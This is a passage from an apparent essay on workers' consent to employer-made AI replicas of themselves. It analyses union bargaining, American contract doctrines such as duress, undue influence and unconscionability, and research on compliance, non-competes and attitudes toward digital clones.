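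Ruth and Owen would need both a veto and a minimum price. If they had only a veto, each would still have reason to sign for $1,000. The company could copy Owen against his will under a minimum price alone, as long as it paid him. With both, Owen can refuse, and Ruth cannot agree to terms that make his refusal ruinous. The veto would still do little for Owen if the company could dismiss him for using it, but union contracts commonly let an employer dismiss staff only for just cause. An arbitrator would then have to decide whether refusing a replica was just cause.

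A union can also help members who want to agree to a replica. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that workers rarely have the technical knowledge or bargaining power to challenge a complex system alone. A union can pay one lawyer to read the company's replica terms for a thousand people, and can notice new uses of the replicas that no single member would see.

### Workers without a union

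This view's most serious practical weakness is that few American workers have a union. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2025, and that unions represented 6.8 per cent, including non-members covered by a union contract. In 1983 the membership rate was 16.5 per cent, according to CEPR, a research centre in Washington.

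Unions represent even fewer of the office workers whom an employer might want to clone. They cover 2.0 per cent of employees in professional and technical services and 1.1 per cent in finance. Coverage is higher in broadcasting and content companies, at 6.2 per cent, and in film and sound recording, at 12.8 per cent. These figures exclude the self-employed, who include many performers and freelance presenters.

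The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. Ruth and Owen could therefore jointly tell the company that neither will accept a replica for less than $1,000 a video. The company generally could not dismiss them for saying so, but it would not have to bargain with them, and either of them could still sign later.

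Contractors are worse off, because the Act does not cover them and competition law may treat an agreement between them on prices as price-fixing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want governments to create "safe harbor" rules that would let information producers bargain jointly with AI companies. They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero unless its producers can limit who uses it. They are writing mainly about journalists, researchers and artists whose work trains AI, but freelance voice actors have the same problem once a company holds a good copy of their voice.

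Terms could also be set for a whole industry at once. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* argues for sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate across an industry, and for boards that set industry standards. A minimum price for replicas set this way would cover workplaces that have never voted for a union. It would also stop companies from undercutting each other with cheaper replicas, which a contract at a single workplace cannot do. But an industry board would be even further from the individual trainer than a union is, so an individual veto would matter more.

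Existing unions may also find the law less helpful in the next few years. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports that the Senate has confirmed a third Republican member of the National Labor Relations Board, and that the Board will now begin to reconsider union-friendly decisions from the Biden years. The Board decides whether an employer has broken its duty to bargain, so a union's challenge to a company's use of replicas depends partly on who sits on the Board.

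## When courts cancel an agreement signed under pressure

Suppose the trainer signed clause B because the manager hinted that refusing could mean losing work. Without a union to take up the complaint, the trainer would have to ask a court to cancel the clause. An American court would probably refuse, because judges generally treat the risk of dismissal as an ordinary part of at-will employment. They cancel agreements only when the employer did something worse than threaten the job, or when the terms are badly one-sided.

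No published decision appears to have applied these rules to a replica clause. The closest is *Lehrman & Sage v. Lovo*, a New York ruling about a voice-cloning company. According to *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, 2025), the ruling dealt partly with whether contracts negotiated online are enforceable. The two voice actors who sued said Lovo had used their recordings for purposes they never agreed to, so the case was not about agreeing under pressure. Anyone advising the trainer therefore has to reason from cases about arbitration clauses, non-compete promises and severance deals.

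### Duress

Most discussions of duress start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Under section 175, a person can cancel a contract if an improper threat induced them to sign and left them no reasonable alternative.

The Institute's earlier 1932 version required a threat that overcame the signer's free will. That test is hard to apply because someone who signs at gunpoint may be thinking clearly and choosing the better of two options. Many courts still use it, and some require the signer to meet both tests.

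*Duress by Threat* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) illustrates the newer test with a supplier who refuses to ship goods unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. The buyer cannot claim duress if someone else sells identical goods. The signer must also have given in because of the threat, though it doesn't matter if a braver person would have refused.

Under Section 176, improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted, to sue in bad faith, or to break the duty of good faith that parties to a contract owe each other. If the resulting deal is unfair, some lawful threats also count, such as a threat to do something that would hurt the other person without much benefiting whoever makes the threat.

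Employers can normally dismiss at-will employees lawfully, and courts have long said that threatening to do what you have a right to do is not duress. *Economic Duress Not a Defense for At-Will Employees Who Sign Contracts* (Commercial Division Blog, 2020) describes a New York judge applying this rule in *Bazylevsky v. VR Advisory Services*. Because the company could dismiss the employee at any time, its threat to do so was not wrongful and could not be duress.

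*Economic Duress* (2023), by the law professor Jonathan Harris in the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal, reviews American employment cases and finds that judges reject duress claims almost uniformly. Harris describes a claim about a refusal to hire as almost certain to fail. In a 2015 Florida case, the court enforced an employment contract that a worker had been given five minutes to sign without his reading glasses. The trainer therefore almost certainly could not cancel clause A for duress if the company presented it before hiring them.

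Under settled New York law, the manager's pressure would not be grounds for canceling clause B, and the same is probably true in most other states. A New York court would not need to decide whether the manager's hint was serious, since even an open threat of dismissal would not be enough.

Clause C is also hard to challenge as duress because the trainer has already lost the job. Courts usually treat severance pay in return for a signature as an ordinary offer. A federal judge in New Jersey did so in 2016 in the case of an employee who objected to the choice she faced when she was dismissed. He noted that her employer had not made her choose between releasing her claims and being fired.

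### Threats that do count

Pressure from an employer can amount to duress when the employer holds back pay that a worker has already earned, because withholding it is itself unlawful. In 2016 a Louisiana appeals court found duress where a company refused to pay an employee's wages until he signed an agreement to repay his training costs. If the trainer's company kept back last month's salary until the trainer signed clause C, most courts would probably find duress. But a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim because the workers could have sued for their wages.

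Another Restatement example is closer to an ordinary threat of dismissal. An employer tells an at-will employee to give up a legal claim against the company or lose the job, and the employee agrees because there is no reasonable alternative. The employer could lawfully have dismissed the employee, but the threat breaches the duty of good faith, so the employee can cancel the agreement.

This example would help a trainer whose company made replica videos without permission and then demanded a signature approving them, because the trainer would be giving up an existing claim under threat of dismissal. But Harris found only one case in recent years that relied on the example, a 1999 decision about an employee who agreed under threat to pay his employer a debt he did not owe. In 1948 the influential judge Learned Hand treated a similar choice, between keeping a job and keeping a claim to money,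 as one the employer was free to offer.

Judges have also been more receptive to duress claims when an employer exploited an employee's particular weakness. In *Gilkerson v. Nebraska Colocation Centers* (2017), a company told an employee he would be dismissed unless he signed away an earlier contract that protected him from dismissal without cause and promised a retirement bonus. The company's president remarked that unemployment "would be tough" for him, since he had health problems and couldn't afford to lose his insurance. A federal appeals court ruled that he could take his duress claim to trial, partly because the new terms were so much worse. It did not decide whether he had been under duress.

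The trainer in clause B has a weaker case for cancellation than Gilkerson, because the trainer gains a fee and gives up little, while Gilkerson lost valuable rights and got only continued work in return. A manager who threatened to have the trainer blacklisted throughout the industry would be taking a bigger risk. In *Mayerson v. Washington Manufacturing* (1972), a federal court in Pennsylvania granted relief to an employee who had been threatened with both blacklisting and dismissal.

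A worker who proves an improper threat must also show that there was no reasonable alternative. Courts often say that the worker could have found another job. In 2006 the highest court of the District of Columbia said this about a tenured professor whose university had threatened to dismiss him, and added that he could have used the university's own procedures or sued to keep his post. A federal court in Pennsylvania has held that needing a job to support a family doesn't create duress unless the employer caused the hardship.

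In 2016, a Utah court was more sympathetic to a woman who had signed a release to get her severance pay. She testified that without the money her family would have been homeless, because they could not have afforded to move to California, where they had somewhere to stay. The judge accepted that such hardship could leave someone with no reasonable alternative.

People who claim duress rarely win. Harris cites a study of 88 duress cases in state courts between 1996 and 2003, not limited to employment. Courts sided with the person claiming duress in nine of them, and in seven of those nine they only sent the case back for further proceedings. *Duress* (2025), an article in the *Benefits Law Journal*, quotes judges who would reserve the defence for "extreme and extraordinary cases".

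### Undue influence

A court can also cancel an agreement because of how the employer's managers pressed for the signature, even if everything they threatened was lawful. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). The police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime in California. According to his complaint, he had gone forty hours without sleep when his principal and the district's superintendent came to his apartment.

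They told him that they wanted to help and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said that if he resigned at once, the incident would stay private and he could still find teaching work elsewhere, but if he didn't, the district would dismiss him and publicise the proceedings. He resigned. A court dismissed the charges the following month, and the district refused to take him back.

Odorizzi's claim of duress failed because the district had a right, and even a duty, to begin dismissal proceedings. But the court let him try to prove undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It looked for a person who was unusually vulnerable at the time and for excessive pressure from the other side. The pressure is likely to be excessive if several of these signs are present together:

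- The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
- One side insists on finishing at once.
- That side puts extreme emphasis on the harm that delay will cause.
- Several people try to persuade one person.
- The person has no outside adviser.
- The persuaders say there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

The court thought Odorizzi would almost certainly have had no complaint if the superintendent had called him in during office hours a day or two later, explained his options, and let him consult a lawyer and decide overnight. The district could still have threatened the same consequences. So an employer can avoid a finding of undue influence by being patient and polite, without giving the worker any better alternative.

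Courts look more closely at persuasion by someone in a position of trust, but the court in Odorizzi held that employment alone does not create such a relationship. It thought this was especially clear when the two sides are negotiating the end of a job, because each should expect the other to look after its own interests. Under that rule, the trainer could not get this closer look just by arguing that employees naturally trust their managers.

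Courts are quite unlikely to cancel clause A under this doctrine if the trainer signed it with the other hiring papers in an ordinary office. Clause B would probably survive too, because a hint in a normal conversation has few of the signs. Courts might or might not cancel clause C. Several of the signs would be present if two managers announced the dismissal, presented the agreement at the same meeting and refused to let the trainer leave with it. The trainer would still have to show an unusual vulnerability, and it is unclear whether the ordinary shock of losing a job is enough.

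### Unconscionability

A judge who cannot find duress or undue influence may still refuse to enforce a term because it is unconscionable. In deciding whether a term is unconscionable, the worker's dependence on the job does count, but only if the terms are also unfair.

The modern doctrine owes much to the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965). A shop sold household goods on instalments under a form contract. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything the customer had bought there, so no item was paid off until all of them were. Mrs Williams owed only $164 on her earlier purchases when she bought a stereo for $514.95. The shop knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month. After she missed payments, it tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

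The appeals court defined unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It added that a gross inequality of bargaining power can make a choice meaningless. It did not decide whether the shop's contract was unconscionable, and sent the case back to the trial court to gather more facts.

California's courts have applied the doctrine to employment in detail, mostly in disputes over clauses that make workers take legal claims to a private arbitrator. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc* (2000), the California Supreme Court recognised that "few employees are in a position to refuse a job" over such a clause. LaFond's *The Private Enforcement of Public Laws in Armendariz* explains that the court still let employers make the clause a condition of employment if it met certain requirements, such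 as preserving workers' rights under anti-discrimination law and binding the employer as well. The agreement in the case did not meet these requirements, and the court refused to enforce it.

California judges look separately for unfairness in how the parties made the agreement (procedural unconscionability) and in its terms (substantive unconscionability). A worker must show some of each. The court in *Armendariz* described this as a sliding scale, so the worse the process was, the less unfair the terms need to be, and vice versa.

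The same court applied this sliding scale to an extreme case in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019). Ken Kho had worked for three years as a technician at a Toyota dealership in Oakland when a junior employee brought several documents to his workstation and waited the three or four minutes it took him to sign them. One was an arbitration agreement whose main paragraph ran to 51 lines of tiny print. Kho had to sign to stay employed, and because the company paid him by the job, reading would have cost him money. Nobody explained the document or gave him a copy.

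The court found an extraordinary degree of procedural unfairness. It said that losing a job can be especially disruptive for someone who has held it for a long time, so pressure on existing staff deserves the same scrutiny as pressure on applicants. Whether the terms themselves were unfair was a closer question. Kho had given up a simple, state-run hearing for unpaid wages, where officials would help him, in exchange for something much like a full civil trial before a retired judge. Given how the company had obtained his signature, the court needed to find only a little unfairness in the terms, and it refused to enforce the agreement. One justice wrote a 55-page dissent, longer than the majority's opinion (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court voids wage dispute arbitration agreement as procedurally unconscionable*, 2019).

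To cancel an agreement, a court must still find some unfairness in its terms. In *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan*, decided in February 2026, the California Supreme Court held that tiny, illegible print affects only the fairness of the process. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Legibility And Prominence Of Arbitration Provisions* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that font size does not change the substance of a term. According to Ettinger's summary (2026), the court sent the case back to the trial judge, and the Chief Justice dissented because she would have ordered arbitration.

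That makes clause B difficult to challenge. The manager's hint is evidence of an unfair process, but a fee, a one-year term and a list of twelve videos are hard to call one-sided. Under settled California law, an unfair process alone does not make a contract unconscionable. A court would probably enforce clause B unless the fee was tiny compared with what the trainer lost.

The trainer has a stronger case against clause A. The trainer signed a standard form that the company would not negotiate, which is enough for a judge to examine its terms closely. The form gives the company permanent rights for any purpose and promises nothing in particular in return. A judge would not have to accept a narrower reading if the company said it meant only to make training videos. As Seyfarth explains, the court in *Fuentes* told judges to resolve ambiguities in these agreements against whoever drafted them.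 A California court would quite likely refuse to enforce clause A, at least for uses unrelated to the trainer's work. That prediction is less certain for other states.

The doctrine could also apply to an employee clone, which the state replica laws do not cover. A permanent right to make one under clause A would be just as one-sided. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* (Adem, Mitchell and Pontious) describes a 2010 case that might help the trainer somewhat. The New Jersey Supreme Court declined to treat a vaguely worded company policy as meaningful consent to the employer reading an employee's emails to her lawyer. That was a privacy case, so a court could easily limit it to monitoring.

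The result for clause C is the hardest to predict. Four weeks' pay seems very little for permanent rights to someone's face, but the trainer could have refused without losing anything they already had. Courts also distinguish an unconscionable term from what California judges call "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain". A trainer who had a week to think and a lawyer to consult would probably lose, but one who had to sign on the spot would have a reasonable chance of winning.

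California's legislature considered relying on this doctrine for replicas. *AB2602* would originally have deemed vague replica clauses unconscionable, but legislators changed that word to "unenforceable" before the bill became law.

### Consideration for changes made mid-job

A contract also needs consideration, meaning each side must give or promise something in exchange. Courts can refuse to enforce a change to an existing deal if one side offers nothing new. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who had signed on for a season at a salmon cannery stopped work and demanded higher pay. The cannery could not replace them in time, so it agreed, but it later refused to pay the increase. The court sided with the cannery because the fishermen had promised only the work they already owed.

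At-will employees usually can't use the same argument against their employer. The company never promised them work next month, so by continuing to employ them it gives them something it did not owe. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld non-competes for which the employees had received only continued employment. Some states require something new, such as a bonus or a raise, for a non-compete signed mid-job, and a judge in one of them might require the same for a replica clause.

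The Economic Policy Institute's *Power in the employment relationship* argues that at-will employment does not fit contract law at all, because it is "missing a promise" and lacks a definite bargain at the start. Courts do not accept this argument, but it is odd that an employer can get a permanent right to someone's face in return for a job it can end the next day.

The trainer's clauses would probably all meet the consideration requirement. The job itself is consideration for clause A at hiring, and continued employment is usually enough if the company presents the form later. The fee for clause B is clearly consideration, even in the stricter states. Four weeks' pay is consideration for clause C unless the company already owed the trainer that money, for instance under its own severance policy. In that case the trainer would have received nothing for the replica and should be able to get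 out of the clause.

### Releases in severance agreements

Severance agreements usually include a release, in which the departing worker promises not to sue the company. Clause C would probably be in the same document. If the release covers age discrimination claims by a worker aged forty or over, the federal Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 requires the employer to advise the worker to consult a lawyer and allow 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it is dismissing a group. The worker has seven days after signing to change their mind.

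These conditions apply to releases of age claims, not to permission to use a likeness. If the company rushed a fifty-year-old trainer into signing, the trainer could probably still sue for age discrimination while the company kept the replica. A lawyer for the trainer might cite the Act as a model of fair process, and Harris thinks judges may already be borrowing from it in duress cases. He considers this a mistake because three weeks to reflect or a lawyer's advice won't necessarily give a worker a better alternative.

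Courts occasionally cancel releases. In *Herrnson v. Hoffman* (2021), an employer gave an employee $16,000 to help in a dispute over back rent and fired him two months later. It then froze the money until he released his age discrimination claims. A federal judge in New York cancelled the release, noting that a threat of eviction can amount to duress and that the employee had received only money that was already his.

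A trainer who regrets agreeing to clause C has to act quickly. Judges may treat someone who keeps the benefits of an agreement as having accepted it, even if they signed under pressure. In 2016 a federal court in North Carolina rejected a duress claim partly because the employee had taken the four weeks' pay the agreement promised. Another court counted 21 months of silence against a former employee. People who sign because they need the money will often have spent it before they find a lawyer.

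By the same reasoning, some courts treat continued work as acceptance, which makes it hard to challenge a clause while still employed. Harris calls this illogical because duress concerns the moment of signing. A trainer who signed clause A in 2024 and first saw the replica in 2026 could at least reply that they had nothing to object to earlier.

### What it costs to go to court

Kho left the dealership in April 2014 and won his case in the California Supreme Court in August 2019. The state's Labor Commissioner had awarded him more than $158,000 in unpaid wages, interest and penalties, and joined the case on his side. The trainer would have no such agency to help and probably much less money at stake. The company could keep making replica videos during the case unless a judge ordered it to stop.

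The trainer would also have to prove the unfairness, which in clause B might mean proving what a manager hinted at in a private conversation. As under the state replica laws, winning would only cancel the company's permission, and the trainer would need a separate claim to recover money for videos already made. If the employer required arbitration, the trainer might have to argue the case in private, and the result would set no precedent for colleagues who had signed the same form.

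None of these doctrines protects a worker who refuses to sign. If the trainer turns down clause B and loses the job, there is no agreement for a court to cancel. Contract law therefore gives workers a reason to sign and challenge the agreement later, although signing makes that challenge harder to win.

*Arbitration Agreements and the Enforcement of Federal Labor Laws* (2022) argues that contract law has never protected employees well from unwanted terms, largely because of at-will employment, and that Congress passed the federal labour laws in response. The statutes on replicas are a similar response, but uncertainty remains. In May 2026, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit were still asking whether a court would use industry custom to decide what counts as a "reasonably specific" description.

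### Why courts keep the rules narrow

Every offer implies a threat not to deal unless the other side accepts the terms. If courts treated the threat of dismissal as improper, workers could later cancel almost any change they had accepted to keep their jobs, including a new commission rate or a confidentiality agreement. Employers could not be sure which contracts were binding. Some might dismiss staff and hire others on the new terms, which would be worse for the workers the rule was meant to protect.

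James Gordley, a legal scholar writing in the same journal issue as Harris, doubts that courts should ask whether a person chose freely. Like Wertheimer, he holds that a patient who pays for a life-saving operation chooses freely. If a rescuer charges a sinking ship 99 per cent of its cargo, he thinks the problem is the price, and a judge should reduce it without cancelling the contract. On this view, a court might let the company keep its right to use the trainer's replica under clause C but make it pay a fair price.

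Experience abroad gives some reason for caution. Germany's highest labour court has developed a duty to bargain fairly, but Martin Löhnig and Philipp Fischinger complain that it has made the law uncertain. They add that a shortage of workers may be weakening employers' traditional advantage. American law is also hard to predict. In *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* (1989), Kostritsky observed that judges manipulate the elements of duress to reach the results they want.

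Harris wants all courts to adopt the "no reasonable alternative" test. To the objection that this would interfere in private bargains, he replies that contracts already depend on public courts, and that for almost three hundred years English judges have released people from bargains made under extreme economic pressure. He concedes that contract law is not an obvious tool for correcting unequal power at work. His test alone would not help the trainer much, because it concerns the worker's alternatives, and most claims fail earlier, when the judge decides that the threat was not improper.

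The worry about unsettling ordinary contracts is a good reason not to treat every threat of dismissal as duress, but a weaker reason to enforce a demand for permanent rights to someone's face. A new commission rate ends with the job, whereas the company can keep using a replica after the worker leaves. Under section 176, a judge could hold that threatening to dismiss someone for refusing such a demand is improper because the terms are unfair and the employer is using its power for an illegitimate purpose. That ruling would not affect pay cuts or new schedules, or clause B, because its terms are fair even though the trainer signed it out of fear.

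## Whether workers feel able to refuse

The trainer's signature on clause B does not show why they signed. They may have feared losing work, wanted the fee, not cared much, or found it awkward to turn down a manager. Someone who thinks a signed and paid agreement is enough for consent would accept any of these reasons except perhaps the fear.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many workers refuse when their employer asks to replicate them. Researchers have instead studied similar requests, and a few have begun asking people about copies of themselves in experiments with no real employer.

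### Handing over an unlocked phone

American police can search someone without a warrant if the person agrees voluntarily, and judges decide afterwards whether the agreement was voluntary. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns tested whether outsiders underestimate how hard it is to say no in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019). They brought 203 students into a university laboratory. An experimenter asked 103 of them to hand over their unlocked phones, which the experimenter would take out of the room "to check for some things". The other 100 only imagined getting this request.

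Of the students who imagined being asked to hand over their phone, 27.6 per cent thought they would, and 14.1 per cent thought a reasonable person would. Of the 103 students who were actually asked, 100 complied, 56 of them without hesitating. Only two voiced any unease or objection. Those who were asked rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who imagined it had predicted 4.1. The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes, so they had little obvious authority.

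The same researchers replicated the result in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), where they asked to read people's browsing histories. About 27 per cent of those who imagined the request said they would agree, while 92 per cent of those who faced it agreed. The gap appeared again when the researchers asked to search bags, and when they used a more representative sample and paid people for accurate predictions.

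Anyone who judges a replica agreement afterwards is in the same position as the students who only imagined the request. The experiments suggest that people in this position tend to overestimate how easy it is to refuse, so a judge or regulator may wrongly think that the trainer could easily have said no.

Sommers and Bohns then repeated the phone request with 105 students, telling about half of them that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Compliance was 90 per cent without this notice and 83 per cent with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were small, so the results are also consistent with a real fall of up to about twenty percentage points.

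About 81 per cent of the students who got the notice said they could have refused without penalty, against 30 per cent of those who got no notice. But the students who faced the request with the notice did not feel significantly freer to refuse. An employer who adds "participation is voluntary" to clause B may therefore convince the trainer that refusing carries no penalty without making the trainer more likely to refuse.

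Sommers and Bohns suggest that people may comply because they defer to authority. They may also want to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, because a refusal implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper. Or they may not think about the request. In an older experiment, people waiting for a photocopier let a stranger go first as readily when he said he had "to make copies" as when he said he was in a rush.

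How people are asked seems to affect whether they agree. In earlier research by Bohns and others, people agreed less often when asked by flyer or email than when asked in person. Sommers and Bohns expected that more people would refuse if they could tick "no" on a form in private, but that a form would make little difference if the person asking stood over them. Ken Kho was asked in person to sign his arbitration agreement, by a colleague who waited at his workstation while he signed.

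These experiments cannot predict how many workers would sign a replica agreement. The students got their phones back within seconds, trusted the university and risked very little. A replica can last for years, and a worker may have days to read the terms, so workers might refuse more often than the students did. But workers also depend on their employer for income, which could make refusing harder for them than it was for the students.

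Police searches are a closer comparison because officers have real power over the people they ask. In Los Angeles in 2006, police asked 16,228 drivers over six months for permission to search, and all but three agreed. In Ohio, consent rates did not fall after the state began requiring officers to tell drivers they were free to go. Many of the Ohio drivers a researcher interviewed had not believed the notice, and some who refused had been searched anyway. Workers could be just as sceptical of a company's promise that nobody will suffer for refusing.

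### Signing a non-compete agreement

A non-compete agreement is a worker's promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Among the comparisons that have large-scale data, it is the closest to a replica request because employers ask for it in much the same way as they would ask for a replica. It is usually a standard form, often included in the hiring papers, and it gives the employer power over the worker that continues after the job ends. In both cases the worker can formally refuse, but may not think much about the consequences until years later.

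For *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) surveyed 11,505 American workers and jobseekers online in 2014. They estimate that 18 per cent, or roughly 28 million people, were working under a non-compete, and that 38 per cent had agreed to one at some point.

Only 10 per cent of workers with a non-compete had tried to negotiate its terms or get something in return. About 17 per cent had consulted a friend, relative or lawyer. Nearly 7 per cent had signed without reading it.

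More than 30 per cent learned of the non-compete only after they had accepted the job. Of these, 26 per cent said they would have reconsidered the offer if they had known. Timing also affected how people saw their options:

| | Learned before accepting the job | Learned after accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to negotiate | 11.6% | 6% |
| Did not negotiate because the terms seemed reasonable | 55% | 46% |
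| Did not negotiate because they assumed they could not | 38% | 48% |

The last two rows cover only people who did not negotiate, and respondents could give more than one reason.

These figures support the distinction, under Nozick's test, between a form that comes with the job offer and one that appears on the first morning. By then the worker has usually turned down other work, and one respondent wrote, "i wasn't trying to make any waves on the first day". People whose employers asked while offering a promotion or a raise were in a better position, and 31 per cent of them negotiated.

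Starr and colleagues also asked signers whether they would still have been hired if they had refused. Of these, 11.4 per cent thought so, 61.6 per cent thought not, and the rest did not know. Some of those who thought not may have been wrong, since an employer might have dropped the clause for a candidate it wanted.

The state replica laws stop courts from enforcing vague clauses but leave employers free to use them. The survey suggests that this may do little to deter employers, because non-competes are nearly as common where courts will not enforce them as where they will. Among workers at employers with a single location, 14 per cent had a non-compete in states that do not enforce them, against 16.5 per cent in the states that enforce them most strictly. If replica clauses follow the same pattern, many workers will sign clause A in California and assume that it binds them.

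The survey cannot give a refusal rate because its questions about signing went only to people who had signed, not to anyone who refused and lost the offer. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, says that almost everyone asked to sign a non-compete does so. It also puts the share of workers asked on or after their first day at 47 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure for late notice from Starr and colleagues. Both sources still describe many employers asking when the worker has little room to object.

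The response rate is another reason for caution, since it was between 2 and 23 per cent, depending on how one counts the people who never opened the invitation. Also, 8.8 per cent of those who reported ever agreeing to a non-compete had discovered at least one only later. A replica might also provoke more resistance than a non-compete, because a non-compete does not affect workers until they want to leave, whereas a company can show colleagues a replica the following week.

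### What workers expect if they refuse

For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues held six discussions with 15 people, including managers, software developers, lawyers and union organisers. The researchers described a fictional app called Amellio, which would collect data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tell employees about their own wellbeing. In the scenario, using the app was optional, but managers encouraged it.

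The researchers sorted the obstacles to consent into four themes: the employer's power over workers, the consequences of that power, the risks of the technology itself, and technical features that make consent hard to limit or withdraw. On the first two themes, participants mentioned fear of losing a job, but also smaller worries about disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. The researchers had proposed discussing the app with a manager as a safeguard, but one participant thought this would be "like outing yourself as someone with concerns."

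Another participant thought a request would be fine if the company made it to everyone, but coercive if it singled somebody out. This matters for replicas because a company often wants a replica of a particular person. The manager who brings clause B to the trainer alone is making the kind of request this participant considered coercive. But when a company asks all staff, a lone refusal among forty signatures is easy to notice.

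The participants' proposed remedies included:

- asking people to opt in, with a guarantee that refusing carries no penalty
- keeping managers from learning who signed up
- letting workers question the manager and the developer as a group
- giving people time to think before they decide
- having an outside body oversee the employer

Participants doubted several of these remedies too. One pointed out that even if the company encrypted the app's data, managers might see who had clicked on it. Another suggested that an employer who cared about health could give people $500 to spend on it without asking what they bought. Saha, one of the researchers, argued in a January 2026 newspaper article that declining a voluntary tool can feel risky even when nobody has mentioned consequences.

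Fifteen participants are too few to show how common these feelings are. All were white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. They were also reacting to a health-monitoring app, which some workers would find more intrusive than a training video and others less. The discussions are better evidence of the different ways an optional request can feel compulsory.

For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops where 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI agents that copy a manager's communication style and decisions and act on the manager's behalf. The managers would therefore be the ones copied, and the workers would have to deal with the copies.

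Managers hoped to hand routine approvals to a clone and spend the time on clients or senior colleagues, but feared being blamed for what it said. Workers feared losing contact with the person who decides on promotions. A vice-president thought a clone could fully take over sessions for new employees because they were repetitive, while a junior worker thought that was when a new employee most needed a real person. Some workers also saw advantages, such as a clone boss that never lost its temper.

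Even managers, who would presumably have more say over their own clones, had doubts about being copied. One said he probably would not authorise a clone, because he did not know what his job would be for if it could do his work. A guarantee against retaliation would not resolve this objection, which is more personal than the fear of dismissal.

Both managers and workers predicted that employees who refused to accept clones would be "filtered out" and replaced by more compliant ones. One worker thought that people with scarce skills could refuse successfully because they had more bargaining power. Workers wanted a right to insist on dealing with a human, and someone suggested that a union could organise appeals against a clone's decisions.

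The stories were deliberately exaggerated fiction, so they are not forecasts of what employers will do. Some workers may also have been less frank because managers sat in the same sessions, although the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge managers. Still, workers who expect to be replaced for refusing have a reason to agree, even if their employer would never replace them.

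### Asking people about copies of themselves

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most direct experiment on being copied. The 61 participants were full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management, and each completed a simulated task from their own field. The human resources staff, for example, had to respond to an employee who complained privately about a manager and asked that nobody file or disclose the complaint.

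A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from each person's answers, reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers. The participants reviewed and corrected the result, which is much like the file COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces. Finally, they decided whether an organisation could store it for others to reuse, and which materials to release. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that AI systems would reuse the knowledge, and told others that human professionals would.

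People were less willing to authorise reuse of their work when the recipient was an AI. Everyone went through the same procedure and only the recipient differed, so this is good evidence that they were reluctant about AI in particular, not just about sharing their work. Those in the AI group expected to lose more control and influence over how others used their expertise, and some worried about being replaced. When they agreed to AI reuse, they released conversations less often than finished work or written reasoning.

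Participants also said that keeping control and getting credit would make them more willing to share with AI, though some preferred to stay anonymous. So the reluctance seems to depend partly on the terms, and an employer might persuade some who refuse by offering better ones.

The experiment shows how people decide when they can refuse without consequences. It involved no boss or salary, and the participants gave up material they had just made for the study, not years of their own messages. It is therefore a poor guide to how many employees would agree at work, but it helps show what they would prefer if they felt free to choose. It also covers only clones of how people work, not faces or voices. There seems to be no comparable experiment with performers.

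Some workers like the idea of a digital copy of themselves. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins for 88 people who answer online surveys for money. Each twin used its owner's earlier answers to fill in new questions when its confidence was high enough, which was about half the time. Afterwards, 48.9 per cent of the workers were interested in using such a twin in future, 28.4 per cent were unsure and 22.8 per cent were unlikely to use one.

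About 70 per cent of the workers saw the automation of tasks as a key benefit, and one interviewee complained of having answered the same economics questions perhaps a thousand times. But only 5.7 per cent fully trusted the twin, and while 36.7 per cent were comfortable sharing data to make it more accurate, 31 per cent were uncomfortable.

This is evidence against the idea that workers accept replicas only under pressure. It is weaker evidence that they would welcome one from an employer. The twin in the study was meant to help survey workers do paid tasks with less effort, like Skellett's model of himself. Under clause B, however, the company keeps the time saved and the trainer gets a fee.

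### Fear, resignation or indifference

Someone who thinks workers' signatures should count can explain much of this evidence without assuming that anyone felt pressured. People may say they value privacy when a researcher asks them to imagine losing it, but care much less in practice. On this reading, the students who handed over their phones acted on their real preferences, and those who predicted a refusal overestimated how much they cared about privacy.

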